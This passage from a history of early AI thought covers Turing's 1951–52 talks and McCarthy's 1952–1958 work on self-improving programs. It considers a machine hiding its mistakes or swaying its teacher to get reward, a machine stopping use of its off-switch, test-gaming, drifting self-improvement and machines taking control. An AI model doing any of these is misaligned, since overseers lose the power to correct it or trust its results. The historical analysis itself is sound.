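### What historians know about the dates

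The BBC broadcast Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* on 15 May 1951 and again on 3 July, on the Third Programme, its radio network for intellectual and cultural subjects. It was the third of five talks by computer pioneers, according to *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), a history of BBC talks on machine intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* puts the audience at about 100,000, based on BBC estimates. No recording survives, as the mathematics website The Aperiodical (2018) notes.

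*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the talk about machines taking control, is harder to date. Copeland gives "c.1951" and writes that Turing presented it on *The '51 Society*, a programme where a panel discussed each guest's talk. In the Turing Digital Archive, the catalogue entry for the typescripts (*AMT/B/4*) calls it a lecture to the society at Manchester and mentions no broadcast, whereas the entry for the May talk (*AMT/B/5*) gives the network and the day. Jones omits it from his list of broadcasts whose texts survive. The programme first aired on 1 November 1951, so if Turing wrote the talk for it, he probably gave it at least five months after the May talk, although Copeland prints it first. His bolder statement, the sentence about taking control, would then also be the later of the two.

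### A schoolmaster with two keys

In his '51 Society talk, Turing questioned the slogan "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He began by contrasting a machine that checks proofs, which is perfectly reliable unless it breaks down, with mathematicians, who are sometimes wrong. Turing thought such mistakes were unavoidable if mathematicians were sometimes to hit on an entirely new method, and remarked that the most reliable people don't usually find new methods. The machines he wanted to build would therefore make mistakes too. On this view, people who want an inventive machine have to accept less certainty about what it will do.

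Turing did not think a machine could show its intelligence by passing a fixed range of tests, however wide, because it might keep making the same mistake, unable to correct itself "or to be corrected by argument from outside". He treats being open to correction as a sign of intelligence. In the misalignment argument, however, the machine that people cannot correct is a highly intelligent one. Both can be true, because a machine might understand an objection and still have a reason to prevent anyone from acting on it.

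So the machine must learn, and Turing was strict about what counts as teaching it. He thought that arranging its experiences so that it built itself into a form planned in advance would be cheating, and hardly better than hiding a person in the machine. To prevent this, he divided the work between two people. A schoolmaster, who may not know in detail how the machine works, teaches it through a typewriter. A mechanic keeps it running but may not teach. If he suspects that it has been operating incorrectly, he may return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there.

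Returning to an earlier state is a real means of control, and stronger than anything in the 1950 paper, since it undoes bad learning without any need to persuade the machine. But the mechanic uses it for faults in the mechanism. A machine that worked perfectly and had learned the wrong lesson would presumably give him no reason to step in. (Turing added that the whole arrangement would only show that the mechanic was honest, and that nobody would bother with it in the experimental stages.)

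The machine's memory lists, in chronological order, everything it has typed or received and every move it has made in its games. The machine also keeps "indexes of experiences", which let it find relevant entries. One index might list words, and another patterns of pieces on part of a Go board. When the machine has to choose, it looks up features of the present situation, finds what it did in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad, and chooses accordingly. If the evidence conflicts, Turing suggested starting with a crude rule, such as doing whatever has the most votes in its favour.

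In an invented example, a chess-playing machine can either castle or capture a pawn, and two features of the position appear in its indexes.

| Feature of the position | Castling: good outcomes / bad outcomes | Capturing: good outcomes / bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| King has not castled | 5 / 1 | 2 / 3 |
| A pawn is undefended | 1 / 0 | 6 / 4 |
| Total | 6 / 1 | 8 / 7 |

Capturing wins by 8 to 6 if each good outcome counts as a vote, but castling wins by 5 to 1 if each bad outcome cancels a good one. The choice made from the same records therefore depends entirely on the counting rule. Turing expected that at a very late stage of its education the machine would have used another index to investigate which rule to use, and might arrive at one that was highly sophisticated and, "one hopes", highly satisfactory. This would be a kind of self-improvement, because the machine would be improving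 the procedure it uses to make all its other choices.

Someone still has to decide which outcomes are good. The rules determine this in chess, but for everything else Turing gave the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In the P-type machine of 1948, these signals fixed or erased entries in a table. The 1951 machine treats them as evidence and generalises from them. It comes to regard conditions that have consistently accompanied pleasure as desirable, and those that have accompanied pain as undesirable. The schoolmaster's expressions of anger might come to seem so ominous that he would no longer need to "apply the cane".

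This is Turing's fullest account of how a machine could come to want something, and it raises a problem that he did not discuss. A pupil who dreads the schoolmaster's anger can avoid it by doing the lesson properly or by hiding his mistakes. A schoolmaster who is not allowed to look inside the machine can't tell a correct lesson from one whose mistakes are well hidden, so he would press the same key in both cases. The machine can't press the keys itself, but it might also learn to influence the schoolmaster through what it types. This would be a case of what researchers now call reward tampering: obtaining a reward by influencing its source instead of doing the intended task.

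Turing also wanted the machine to make some choices from a tape of random zeros and ones. The experimenter could steer its development by faking a few of them. If he fixed ten particular choices so that the machine developed well, about one ordinary machine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would make the same ten choices by chance and do as well. Turing conceded that this estimate could not be accurate, because "degree of development" is subjective.

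### From outstripping to control

Turing then asked his listeners to assume that such machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He expected religious opposition, as in Galileo's day, and opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought the intellectuals were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep their intelligence up to the standard set by the machines.

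In the typescript that Copeland prints, a phrase copied in by hand from Turing's own version adds that the intellectuals would be busy "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". The text that *Philosophia Mathematica* printed in 1996 lacks this phrase. Turing presents the work as good news about employment, but the phrase matters because it describes the people best qualified to supervise the machines as struggling to follow them.

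Turing reaches his conclusion in two more sentences. His argument is as follows, though the order is partly a reconstruction, because he mentions outstripping before he gives the reasons for it.

1. Machines that closely simulate the human mind can exist. (He assumes this for the sake of argument.)
2. They would not die.
3. They could converse with each other and so sharpen their wits.
4. So it would probably not take long, once machine thinking had started, for it "to outstrip our feeble powers".
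5. So at some stage people should expect the machines to take control.

The second and third premises give the fourth only modest support. A mathematician spends perhaps 25 years learning and 40 working, and then somebody else has to begin again, whereas a machine could keep everything it had learned for centuries. This advantage would take a human lifetime to show, so it can't explain why machines would outstrip people *quickly*. Conversation could work faster. Two machines can improve at chess by playing each other, because the rules determine who has won. On questions with no such test, they might only confirm each other's errors, and people can also learn from conversation. Turing had given a better reason to expect speed a few minutes earlier, when he described a machine that works out better rules for making its own choices, but he does not mention it again here.

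Turing wrote in his talk that there would be "no question of the machines dying". He did not say that they would want to survive, though an annotator of an online copy takes the remark to mean that they will have a survival instinct. Something that doesn't die, such as a stone, need not make any effort to survive. A machine that wanted to stay switched on would be much harder to correct.

The last step is weaker still. Turing writes "therefore", but intelligence alone does not give anyone control. The cleverest person in a government is seldom its head, and clever advisers mostly remain advisers. One can reply that advisers are only slightly cleverer than the people they serve, and that they retire. An adviser who was far cleverer, had served for 200 years and had trained every minister would be better placed to take control, and Turing's remark that the machines would not die perhaps helps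 his argument most here. Even so, the argument needs a premise about how the machines come to have control.

Turing may have meant that people would hand control to the machines. In his 1947 lecture he already expected the ACE to take over its programmers' work as that work became routine. In 1951 he also said that the machines would take control "in the way that is mentioned" in *Erewhon*, where people lose their position through dependence and no machine has to plan anything. He could also have meant that the machines would seize control, but they would need a reason to want it and a means of getting it. Turing gave neither, and the machine he had just described played chess, Go and possibly bridge. The first reading therefore fits the talk better, and "take control" may suggest something more active than he meant, although a single reference to a novel is weak evidence of how he thought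 it would happen.

On the first reading, people could lose control to machines that did exactly what they were taught. People would keep the formal right to take decisions back from the machines, but using it would mean returning to their own slower and worse judgment.

### Turning off the power

Listeners to Turing's May broadcast had just heard the opposite view. Douglas Hartree, who opened the series ten days before Turing spoke, had said that the machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Jones recounts that Max Newman, the professor of mathematics at Manchester who had brought Turing there, gave a similar assurance on 8 May.

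Turing's reply began from the universality of digital computers. If a brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, then a computer with enough storage and speed, suitably programmed, will behave like a brain. He admitted that the brain's behaviour might not be calculable, since the astronomer Sir Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics made it unpredictable even in theory. Existing computers were also too small, and Turing thought he would probably need one at least a hundred times the size of the Manchester machine. The larger obstacle was that nobody knew what program to write. He compared the task to writing a book about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island without enough paper.

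He then accepted Hartree's point but denied that it was reassuring. As in 1950, he replied that people can give orders without knowing what will follow from them, and he now compared them to someone who plants a seed without understanding germination. On this view, a machine could obey every order and still do something its owner never wanted. Turing was thinking of the better case, in which the machine does something interesting that nobody anticipated, and he said we should be pleased when a machine surprises us.

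After the rational arguments came what he called the irrational ones. Many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine, he said, simply because they do not like it, and one can see why. The reasons he gives amount to an argument of their own:

1. If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do.
2. In that case, people may or may not be able to keep it in a subservient position.
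3. Even if they could, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would as a species feel "greatly humbled".
4. This is much more likely to happen soon than our being superseded by the pig or the rat.
5. So it "is certainly something which can give us anxiety".

Turing asks only "and then where should we be?" and doesn't describe what would happen if people couldn't keep the machine subservient. He gives details only for the case where people do keep it subservient but still feel humbled.

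In the third premise, Turing says that an off-switch would not save our pride. He doesn't argue that it would fail to keep people safe. "Even if we could" leaves open whether the switch would work, and he gives no example of its failing. He mentions "danger and humiliation" in the next sentence, so he seems to have thought that something besides pride was at stake, but he doesn't say what.

The words "at strategic moments" suggest a difficulty. Someone guarding against a cleverer machine would have to recognise when it was about to do something harmful. Turing had just told his listeners that they need not understand how their orders lead to the machine's behaviour, so that person would have to judge from the outside. He would also have to be willing to lose whatever the machine was doing for him, which Butler had thought people would find impossible. If the machine had an aim and knew about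 the switch, it would also have a reason to prevent its use. Turing's machine has no aim in this talk, so the last problem cannot arise.

Turing uses the pig and the rat to explain why people don't already worry about being superseded. Either animal could theoretically overtake us, but we have lived with them for so long "without their intelligence much increasing" that we have stopped thinking about it, and we assume it would take several million years. Like Butler's professor, who feared none of the machines of his own day, Turing is arguing from rates of change. He says that machines, if they overtake us at all, will almost certainly do so within the next millennium, which makes the danger "remote but not astronomically remote".

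Turing went further than in 1950, when he dismissed the fear that humans would lose their commanding position. He still thought the fear was an irrational reason to disbelieve in thinking machines. But he now accepted that the prospect could reasonably worry people, and he declined to offer the customary "grain of comfort", a promise that some human characteristic would always be beyond a machine. He proposed no precautions and didn't suggest stopping. He did hope that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, which he thought would be unpleasant in the way that artificial flowers are. He ended the talk by hoping that trying to make a thinking machine would help people find out how they themselves think.

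Jones writes that the only broadcaster he knew of who recognised that computers might raise social issues was Norbert Wiener, who had warned on the BBC two weeks earlier about factories without workers. That seems unfair to Turing, since the prospect of machines outthinking our species is also a social issue. But listeners may well have remembered parts of the talk other than this warning. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey wrote to Turing immediately after hearing it, and the catalogue summary in the Bodleian Libraries' *Strachey's letter to A.M. Turing, 1951* mentions the general problems of thinking machines and a program for playing draughts.

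### Appetites: the discussion of January 1952

Turing does not say in either talk what the machines would want. In the May talk he gives them no wants at all. In the '51 Society talk their only wants come from the schoolmaster's keys, and he does not connect the keys with the machines' taking control, which he discusses a few minutes later. If the schooling had worked, the machines would presumably want what the schoolmaster approved of, and it is unclear why people should then mind the machines being in charge, or why the machines should want to be.

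Someone else raised the question in a discussion with Turing that the BBC recorded on 10 January 1952, titled *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* The other participants were Newman, Geoffrey Jefferson and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who chaired it. The Third Programme broadcast it on 14 and 23 January. Copeland calls it the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence. In her biography of Turing, *Alan M. Turing* (centenary edition, 2012), his mother Sara recalls that he argued vigorously, had some mild support from Newman, and bore the brunt of the objections. Her non-expert friends found the discussion amusing and mostly comprehensible.

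Braithwaite argued that a thinking machine would need something like appetites. An ordinary feedback device adjusts itself to one particular feature of its surroundings, while people and animals can adjust to almost any feature, depending on which one they are attending to. What they attend to depends on their interests, and their interests depend mainly on appetites, desires, drives and instincts, which he called "springs of action". He concluded that a machine would need springs of action to learn from experience in general, and that a machine kept as a "domestic pet" and spoon-fed with problems would never learn as people do.

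Braithwaite went on to suggest that the machine might need emotions to switch it to a different way of working when its surroundings were too far from satisfying its appetites. It might also need to be able to go to bed with a neurosis to protect itself from a hostile environment, just as it already had a fuse that blew if the current threatened "its continued existence". This comes nearer to the later argument than anything Turing said about motives. Braithwaite's machine has wants other than the task it has been set. It has them because it is a good general learner, and one of their functions is to protect it. The fuse cuts the power to protect the machine, rather than to protect people from it as in the May talk.

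Newman pointed out that Braithwaite had first said a machine couldn't learn without appetites and was now saying it could think without a sense of duty or a will. Braithwaite answered that the problems raised by a machine with appetites "are not properly our concern today", and moved on to ask whether a machine could make up new concepts. Nobody on the panel asked what would happen if a machine's appetites conflicted with what people wanted.

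Turing did respond to the part about emotions. He said he did not plan to teach a machine to throw temperamental scenes, but he thought such effects were likely to occur "as a sort of by-product of genuine teaching". They would probably be distinctly different from the human ones, though recognisable as variations on them, and teachers would be more interested in curbing them than in encouraging them. He was predicting that training would give a machine dispositions that nobody set out to teach and that its teachers would rather it didn't have, which is a large part of the fourth step. However, he was talking about displays of temper, and he assumed that teachers could curb them.

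Two other exchanges come close to the same subject. Jefferson said he would be impressed by a machine that rejected a program because it was offended, and told Newman and Turing it would have nothing to do with it. Newman replied that he could easily make the machine print those words and that Jefferson would rightly call it a trick. Both men treated a machine's refusal of instructions as possible evidence of thought, not as a safety problem. Later Jefferson supposed that computers, at least, were infallible. Turing replied that they made mistakes and also sometimes had not done "quite the calculation one had expected", which one might call a "misunderstanding". As in his 1947 remark about saying exactly what one means, he was describing a nuisance for programmers.

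He also explained more clearly than in 1951 why a learning machine might speed up. In his own experiments, the machine had learned so slowly that he had to intervene a great deal. But he hoped for a "snowball effect", in which a machine learning one thing would probably also learn to learn more efficiently, until it was picking up things its teachers had planned to teach it later. This supports the claim that machines would overtake humans better than the remarks about dying and conversation do, but in the 1952 discussion Turing used it to argue that machines could learn and said nothing about their overtaking anyone.

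### How soon, and how soon what

People often quote Turing's dates as though they all referred to the arrival of human-level machines. They are estimates of different things.

| Source | Turing's estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| Turing in *Mind*, 1950 | about fifty years, so about 2000 | when a computer could play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator has at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes |
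| The same paper | the end of the century | when usage and educated opinion would have changed enough for people to speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction |
| *Can Digital Computers Think?*, May 1951 | probably by the end of the century | when it would be possible to program a machine whose typed answers were extremely hard to tell from a man's |
| The same talk | almost certainly within the next millennium, if at all | when machines might supersede people in intelligence |
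| The '51 Society talk, about 1951 | "not long" after machine thinking starts | how soon machines would outstrip human powers |
| The same talk | "at some stage" | when machines would take control |
| Radio discussion, January 1952 | at least 100 years, so 2052 or later | when a machine would stand any chance in the test with no questions barred |

The thousand years in the May talk are consistent with the "not long" of the other talk, because the millennium is an outer limit. Turing gave it to show that the danger was nearer than the pig's several million years. If machines could pass for people by 2000 and outstripped them soon afterwards, the danger would arrive some 900 years before that limit. He never gave a date for machines taking control.

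The change between May 1951 and January 1952 is harder to explain. Copeland thinks the later estimate concerns a more substantial success, and restates it as the time by which juries would mistake the machine for a human as often as they mistake a man for a woman in the original parlour version of the game. But Newman's question was less demanding than that. He remarked that it would be a long time before the machine stood "any chance" with no questions barred, and Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say." The May estimate had no five-minute limit either, and it required that it be extremely difficult to guess whether a man or the machine was answering. One line of radio dialogue isn't enough to tell whether Turing had become more cautious in eight months or was agreeing with a colleague without much thought for what he had said before.

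The panel's size estimates were just as rough. Turing said the existing machine could store half a million digits and thought it fair to count each digit as a nerve cell. Jefferson put the brain at ten to fifteen thousand million cells and concluded that matching it would take 20,000 or more such machines, which is 200 times the minimum Turing had suggested in May. Jefferson doubted that size was the only difficulty. Turing insisted that size was what mattered because, with enough storage, his first computer could do anything that any machine could do.

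Newman worried more about speed. He said that in an hour or two he could write a routine to analyse chess completely, if nobody minded its running for thousands of millions of years. He thought engineers were most unlikely ever to make computers more than a thousand or two times faster, and even at two thousand times the speed, a run of a thousand million years would take half a million years. Computers have since sped up by far more than he predicted. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty, but pointed out that brains manage to think within a reasonable time, so the difficulty might be smaller than it looked.

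## McCarthy from 1952 to 1959: self-improving programs without a warning

In the summer of 1952, John McCarthy, then 24, was at Bell Telephone Laboratories working on a paper about machines that solve problems. The BBC had broadcast Turing's discussion with Newman, Jefferson and Braithwaite half a year earlier. Over the next seven years McCarthy wrote about programs that improve themselves, and about improving the part of a program that does the improving, but he did not warn that people might lose control of such a program.

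This section is based on three texts, none of which mentions losing control of machines. McCarthy wrote *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* in 1952 and published it in 1956. He wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon in 1955, and read *Programs with Common Sense* to a conference in November 1958. The research plans that the four men attached to the Dartmouth proposal don't mention losing control either, nor does the discussion that followed the 1958 paper.

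McCarthy's letters from the decade or his technical work on programming languages might still contain a warning, but he doesn't seem to have written much else about intelligent machines. In *John McCarthy*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Nilsson (2012) reports McCarthy's claim that he wrote nothing on the subject in his first years at Stanford, from 1953 to early 1955. Technical papers and grant applications are unlikely to record a scientist's worries, so the lack of a warning in these texts is only weak evidence of what he thought in private. He did take up the question of control in the 1970s.

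### Problems that come with a test

McCarthy became interested in thinking machines at a symposium on the brain at Caltech in September 1948. According to Nilsson, his first idea involved two simple abstract machines, one representing a brain and the other its environment. The mathematician John von Neumann encouraged him to write this up. McCarthy held back because he wanted a machine to contain explicit knowledge, and he thought the brain machine would lack it even if it behaved intelligently. In 1952 he tried a narrower problem.

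McCarthy calls a problem well defined if there is a test that confirms any correct solution in a finite number of steps. Given a wrong solution, the test may either reject it or run forever. A Turing machine, the abstract computer of Turing's 1936–37 paper, can carry out any such test, so McCarthy could put all well-defined problems into one form. If the Turing machines are numbered and fₘ(n) is the result that machine m produces from the number n, then a problem is a pair of numbers, m and r, and a solution is any n for which fₘ(n) = r. Finding a solution means inverting the function, or working backwards from the result r to an input n.

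For example, machine m might produce 1 from any factor of 8,051 other than 1 and 8,051, and 0 from every other number. When r = 1, the problem is then to find such a factor. A machine can solve it by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on until it reaches 83, on the 82nd attempt.

This method always finds a solution if one exists, provided the machine limits the number of steps it spends on each candidate and returns later with a higher limit. Otherwise it could get stuck on a candidate whose test never ends. If there is no solution, the search may never stop, because no Turing machine can detect every such case. The method is also far too slow for hard problems. McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays in some order.

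He therefore proposed searching for methods instead of answers. The machine would try out procedures that compute an answer from the statement of the problem, or, one level up, procedures that generate such procedures. In the last and sketchiest part of the paper, the machine has a collection of formal theories and keeps estimates of how valid and relevant each one is. A rule called an action scheme revises these estimates, perhaps proposes an answer, and then computes a new action scheme to take its own place. McCarthy wanted the procedures that people supply to be "improvable by the methods built into the machine". (He elaborated the paper somewhat before it appeared, so this remark may be later than 1952.)

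However much this machine changes its own methods, the test stays the same, because m and r are supplied from outside the machine. The machine might waste years on useless theories, but it cannot make a wrong answer pass. Its aim can be wrong here only if somebody has stated the wrong test.

It is easy to write a test that a program can pass without doing what the tester wants. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists, but tests only whether its output is in ascending order. A program that always outputs an empty list will pass, and a search that begins with the simplest programs will probably find it early. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this test. But nobody can write a complete test for bringing up a child well or running a good hospital. Anyone who gives such a job to McCarthy's machine has to substitute something testable, such as exam marks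 or waiting times, and the machine will then find whatever satisfies the substitute. The makers of the coin agent had the same problem.

McCarthy gives no example like these. He concedes in the paper's last remark that "not every worthwhile problem is well-defined", but he is referring to cases where people have a more or less satisfactory answer and can't decide in a reasonable time whether a better one exists. A salesman planning a route through fifty towns, for instance, knows he wants a short route but has difficulty knowing when to stop looking. McCarthy does not discuss people who cannot say what they want.

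Some other remarks in the paper are closer to later concerns than its main argument. McCarthy points out that most statements in the machine's theories need not have a meaning that anyone could specify in advance, although someone observing its internal mechanism might work out how the machine was using one of them. Like Turing's ignorant teacher, the designer would have to study the machine to find out what it had come to believe. McCarthy also allows that some of the machine's statements might be normative, or about what should be done. His examples concern which axioms to use next and which theory to drop, so they govern only the machine's reasoning.

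In a 1982 commentary, McCarthy wrote that the approach hadn't seemed promising even at the time. He had spent most of that period thinking about methods that use knowledge of facts, but couldn't yet make them definite enough to publish.

### Turing's refusal and Shannon's reading of Butler

McCarthy could have come across the idea of losing control of machines in what he and his colleagues were reading. On 18 May 1953 he and Shannon invited Turing to contribute to *Automata Studies*, the collection in which the 1952 paper eventually appeared. In his reply of 3 June, which Gonçalves quotes, Turing declined because he had been working for two years on the mathematics of morphogenesis, the process by which living things acquire their shapes. He expected "to get back to cybernetics very shortly", but he died a year later.

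In their preface to the collection, McCarthy and Shannon discuss Turing's imitation game as a definition of thinking. They like it because it avoids metaphysical notions such as consciousness, but object that a machine might pass by looking up memorised replies in a suitable "dictionary". Turing's article in *Mind* also contains the "Heads in the Sand" objection, so if McCarthy read it through, he had seen Turing raise the fear of losing command and dismiss it within a single page. The passages Gonçalves quotes from the preface are about whether the test is a good one.

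In *Computers and Automata* (1953), Shannon, the founder of information theory, reviewed machines that do logic and play games. He opened with a summary of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and called "The Book of the Machines" "disturbingly prophetic", because computers and control systems were taking over the functions of animals and people to a far greater degree than Butler had envisaged. He didn't explain what was disturbing about this, and the rest of the article surveys actual machines. Two years later he signed the Dartmouth proposal, which contains no similar remark.

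Gonçalves also notes that the founders of artificial intelligence, unlike Turing and Norbert Wiener, did not emphasise that machines might make people unnecessary in most white-collar work.

### The Dartmouth proposal

The summer project was McCarthy's idea. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, recollections he wrote in 1987, he explains how he chose its name. Shannon had wanted a modest title for *Automata Studies* to avoid seeming arrogant, which ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian, and for the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast", so he called the subject artificial intelligence. He and Shannon disagreed about the danger of claiming too much. A prediction that machines would take control would have been a much larger claim than the name, and this may be part of the reason nobody made it.

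In the proposal, dated 31 August 1955, McCarthy and his colleagues asked for a two-month study by ten men. They based it on the conjecture that people could in principle describe learning, and "any other feature of intelligence", precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They planned to look for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve kinds of problems "now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. Although their conjecture was broad, they did not say that the machines would overtake people.

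Gonçalves contrasts the conjecture with Turing's later view that a machine acquires most of its behaviour from experience rather than from precise instructions. The contrast fits the proposal's opening paragraph better than the rest, because the four also listed artificial neural networks as a topic, and Minsky planned to work on a machine that learned by trial and error.

Self-improvement is the fifth of seven topics in the 1955 proposal for the summer's research, and it gets three sentences. McCarthy and his colleagues write that a truly intelligent machine will probably "carry out activities which may best be described as self-improvement", that some schemes for this exist and deserve further study, and that people can probably study the question abstractly as well. They don't consider how far or how fast the improvement might go, or by what standard a changed machine would count as improved.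 Good's idea of an intelligence explosion came ten years later.

The four individual research plans contain more of the ideas that people later used to build the misalignment argument. Minsky's machine learns to seek goals when given a criterion of success or failure. It builds an abstract model of its environment and tries out solutions in the model before acting. A machine that did all this well could plan, and could in principle plan ways to get around people. But Minsky takes the criterion as given and doesn't discuss what the machine would do with a bad one.

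Rochester complained that a computer follows its rules "slavishly", without originality or common sense, and he hoped that randomness would help it overcome "the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer". But he saw that the randomness needed guidance. He expected that executing a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps would cause chaos, after which the machine would probably "try something forbidden" or stop. This is the closest the proposal comes to describing a dangerous machine, and the only danger is to the experiment. Rochester also wrote that an error in a computer's control "can do nearly anything", by which he meant a hardware fault that makes it carry out the wrong instruction. Shannon wanted to begin with a simple environment that was indifferent to the machine rather than hostile, and he did not mention a machine being hostile to its environment.

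McCarthy planned to study language. He thought trial and error would lead to complicated behaviour only if a machine applied it at a high level, by forming conjectures and testing them. He thought English was good for this because it is concise and lets its users talk about themselves, including their progress on a problem. He wanted an artificial language with the same properties, and hoped to use it to program a machine to learn to play games well.

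The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Most people came for short periods that did not all overlap, and McCarthy recalled no real joint work. He continued with his plan for a language, and in 1958 he had a design for a program that would use it.

### Five requirements for a program that learns

McCarthy presented the design at a symposium of the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, where Turing had worked on the ACE. The program, which he called the advice taker, would act by drawing conclusions from sentences people gave it. Its main advantage would be that people could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it" about its surroundings and what they wanted, with little or no knowledge of how it worked. McCarthy says a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a sufficiently wide class of the immediate consequences of what it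 is told and what it already knows.

The long-term aim was a program that learns from experience as effectively as people do. McCarthy gives five features that a system should have if it is to evolve intelligence of human order:

1. The system can represent every kind of behaviour, so it must be able either to construct arbitrary automata or to write programs in a general-purpose language.
2. There is a simple way to express interesting changes in behaviour.
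3. Every aspect of behaviour except the most routine is improvable, and in particular "the improving mechanism should be improvable".
4. The system has, or develops, concepts of partial success, because clear successes and failures come too rarely on difficult problems.
5. The system can create subroutines, which are pieces of program that it can reuse as units, and can recognise which of them are likely to be powerful.

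His reason for the second requirement was that a small change in what a program does may need a large and improbable change in its code. He compared this to an animal whose genes were a set of blueprints. A random change to a blueprint would usually produce a wart or parts that didn't meet, and hardly ever a slightly better animal.

The third requirement goes beyond ordinary learning. Turing's P-type machine changed its table as it learned, but always by the same rule of pencil and ink. McCarthy's system would be able to change the rule as well. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of present-day programs that improve themselves, makes the same distinction and classes Turing's child machine among systems whose learning algorithms stay fixed. That description fits the P-type machine, but it fits the machine in his '51 Society talk less well,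 because that machine was to revise its own rule for weighing evidence. The survey traces concrete algorithms for self-improvement to a 1987 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey. McCarthy had stated the requirement 29 years earlier, though he had no algorithm to meet it.

McCarthy also doesn't say who decides whether a change to the improving mechanism is an improvement. This became a practical problem in EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s described by Ren and colleagues. EURISKO stored its own rules of thumb as objects in Lisp, McCarthy's programming language, so it could rewrite them. Its success depended heavily on its user, who had to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules by hand. In the 1952 paper, the fixed test determined what counted as an improvement. In the 1958 paper nearly everything is open to improvement, presumably including the standard the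 system uses to judge itself. McCarthy doesn't mention the possibility that a system that revised its standard along with its methods might move steadily away from what its makers wanted while rating each change as an improvement.

He was not planning to build that system yet, and concentrated on the second requirement, on the principle that a program can learn only what it is also capable of "being told". Programmers mostly give a computer orders, whereas people mostly tell each other facts and add a few orders to say what they want. McCarthy thought facts were better because the program can combine them with what it already knows, their order matters less, which makes "afterthoughts" easier, and the instructor needs to know less about the program's current state. The drawback of that last advantage is that the instructor, like Turing's schoolmaster, also has less idea of how the machine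 will do what he asks.

### How the advice taker gets to the airport

McCarthy's example is a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to go to the airport. The solution is to walk to the car and drive. These are the main premises the program is to use to work this out. A comma means "and", and an arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right".

| Premises | Meaning |
|---|---|
| at(I, desk); at(desk, home); at(car, home); at(home, county); at(airport, county) | where everything is |
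| walkable(home); drivable(county) | where walking and driving are possible |
| walkable(p), at(a, p), at(b, p), at(I, a) → can(go(a, b, walking)) | if a and b are both in a walkable area p, and I am at a, I can walk from a to b |
| drivable(p), at(a, p), at(b, p), at(car, a), at(I, car) → can(go(a, b, driving)) | if a and b are both in a drivable area p, the car is at a, and I am at the car, I can drive from a to b |
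| did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y) | after going to a place, I am there |
| want(at(I, airport)) | the wanted result |
| (x → can(y)), (did(y) → z) → canachult(x, y, z) | if situation x makes action y possible, and y brings about z, then y is a way of getting from x to z |
| canachult(x, y, z), canachult(z, u, v) → canachult(x, prog(y, u), v) | two such actions, one after the other, make a plan |
| x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y) | if x is true now, and doing y and then z leads from x to a wanted result w, do y |

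The deduction runs as follows:

1. The man is at the desk, and the desk and the car are both at home, which is walkable. So he can walk to the car, and if he does, he will be at the car.
2. Home and the airport are both in the county, which is drivable, and the car is at home. So once he is at the car he can drive to the airport, and if he does, he will be at the airport.
3. Walking and then driving is therefore a plan that leads from being at the desk to being at the airport.
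4. He is at the desk, and want(at(I, airport)) is among the premises. The last rule gives do(go(desk, car, walking)).

The program carries out any conclusion that has the form of an order. The earlier steps only work out what is possible, and the last rule produces the order that starts the action. It applies when the starting situation holds, the plan works, and the result is wanted. None of these conditions covers what the plan would use up or what else it would bring about.

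If somebody adds premises under which phoning for a taxi and riding in it would also work, the rule yields an order to phone for a taxi as well as an order to walk to the car. It cannot select one because it does not compare plans.

Side effects are a worse problem. Suppose the man's family needs the car, and somebody tells the program that if he drives to the airport, the family will be stranded. The program can deduce that the plan will strand them, but it can still deduce the order to walk to the car. In the kind of logic McCarthy proposed, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after someone adds more, so a new fact can give the program more to do but can't cancel an order it could already deduce. To stop the trip, someone would have to remove the want, rewrite the last rule, or keep some of the premises from reaching the part of the program that makes deductions.

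This is awkward for a program that people were supposed to correct by talking to it, and especially for the idea that they could easily add afterthoughts. A warning might have some effect through the procedures that choose which premises to use. McCarthy expected the program's intelligence, "if any", to lie in these procedures, but he described them only as ways of finding facts that help to reach the goal. He also planned a short list of "standing orders" that would hardly ever change. He wanted it for instructions on looking up relevant facts and hadn't worked out its contents, though it might seem a natural place for prohibitions.

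McCarthy later worked on logics in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Nilsson describes the main one, circumscription, and traces it to the difficulty of stating all of an action's preconditions and everything the action does or doesn't change. McCarthy needed it to make common-sense reasoning work.

In the premises, "want" takes a result but no person, so whatever follows it is both what the man wants and what the program acts on. There is no way to write that the man wants one thing and the program is pursuing another.

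### Bar-Hillel's taxi

Some of this came up as soon as McCarthy had finished speaking. The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in the *Journal of Half-Baked Ideas*, which I. J. Good had recently proposed founding. In *Discussion of the Paper*, printed with it, Bar-Hillel argued that "Walk from your desk to your car!" could not possibly follow from the premises in any serious sense, because it might be cheaper to take a taxi, or the man might decide to cancel his flight "or to do a hundred other things". McCarthy had also left out time, though the right answer depends on when the plane leaves, how far away the airport is and how fast the car goes.

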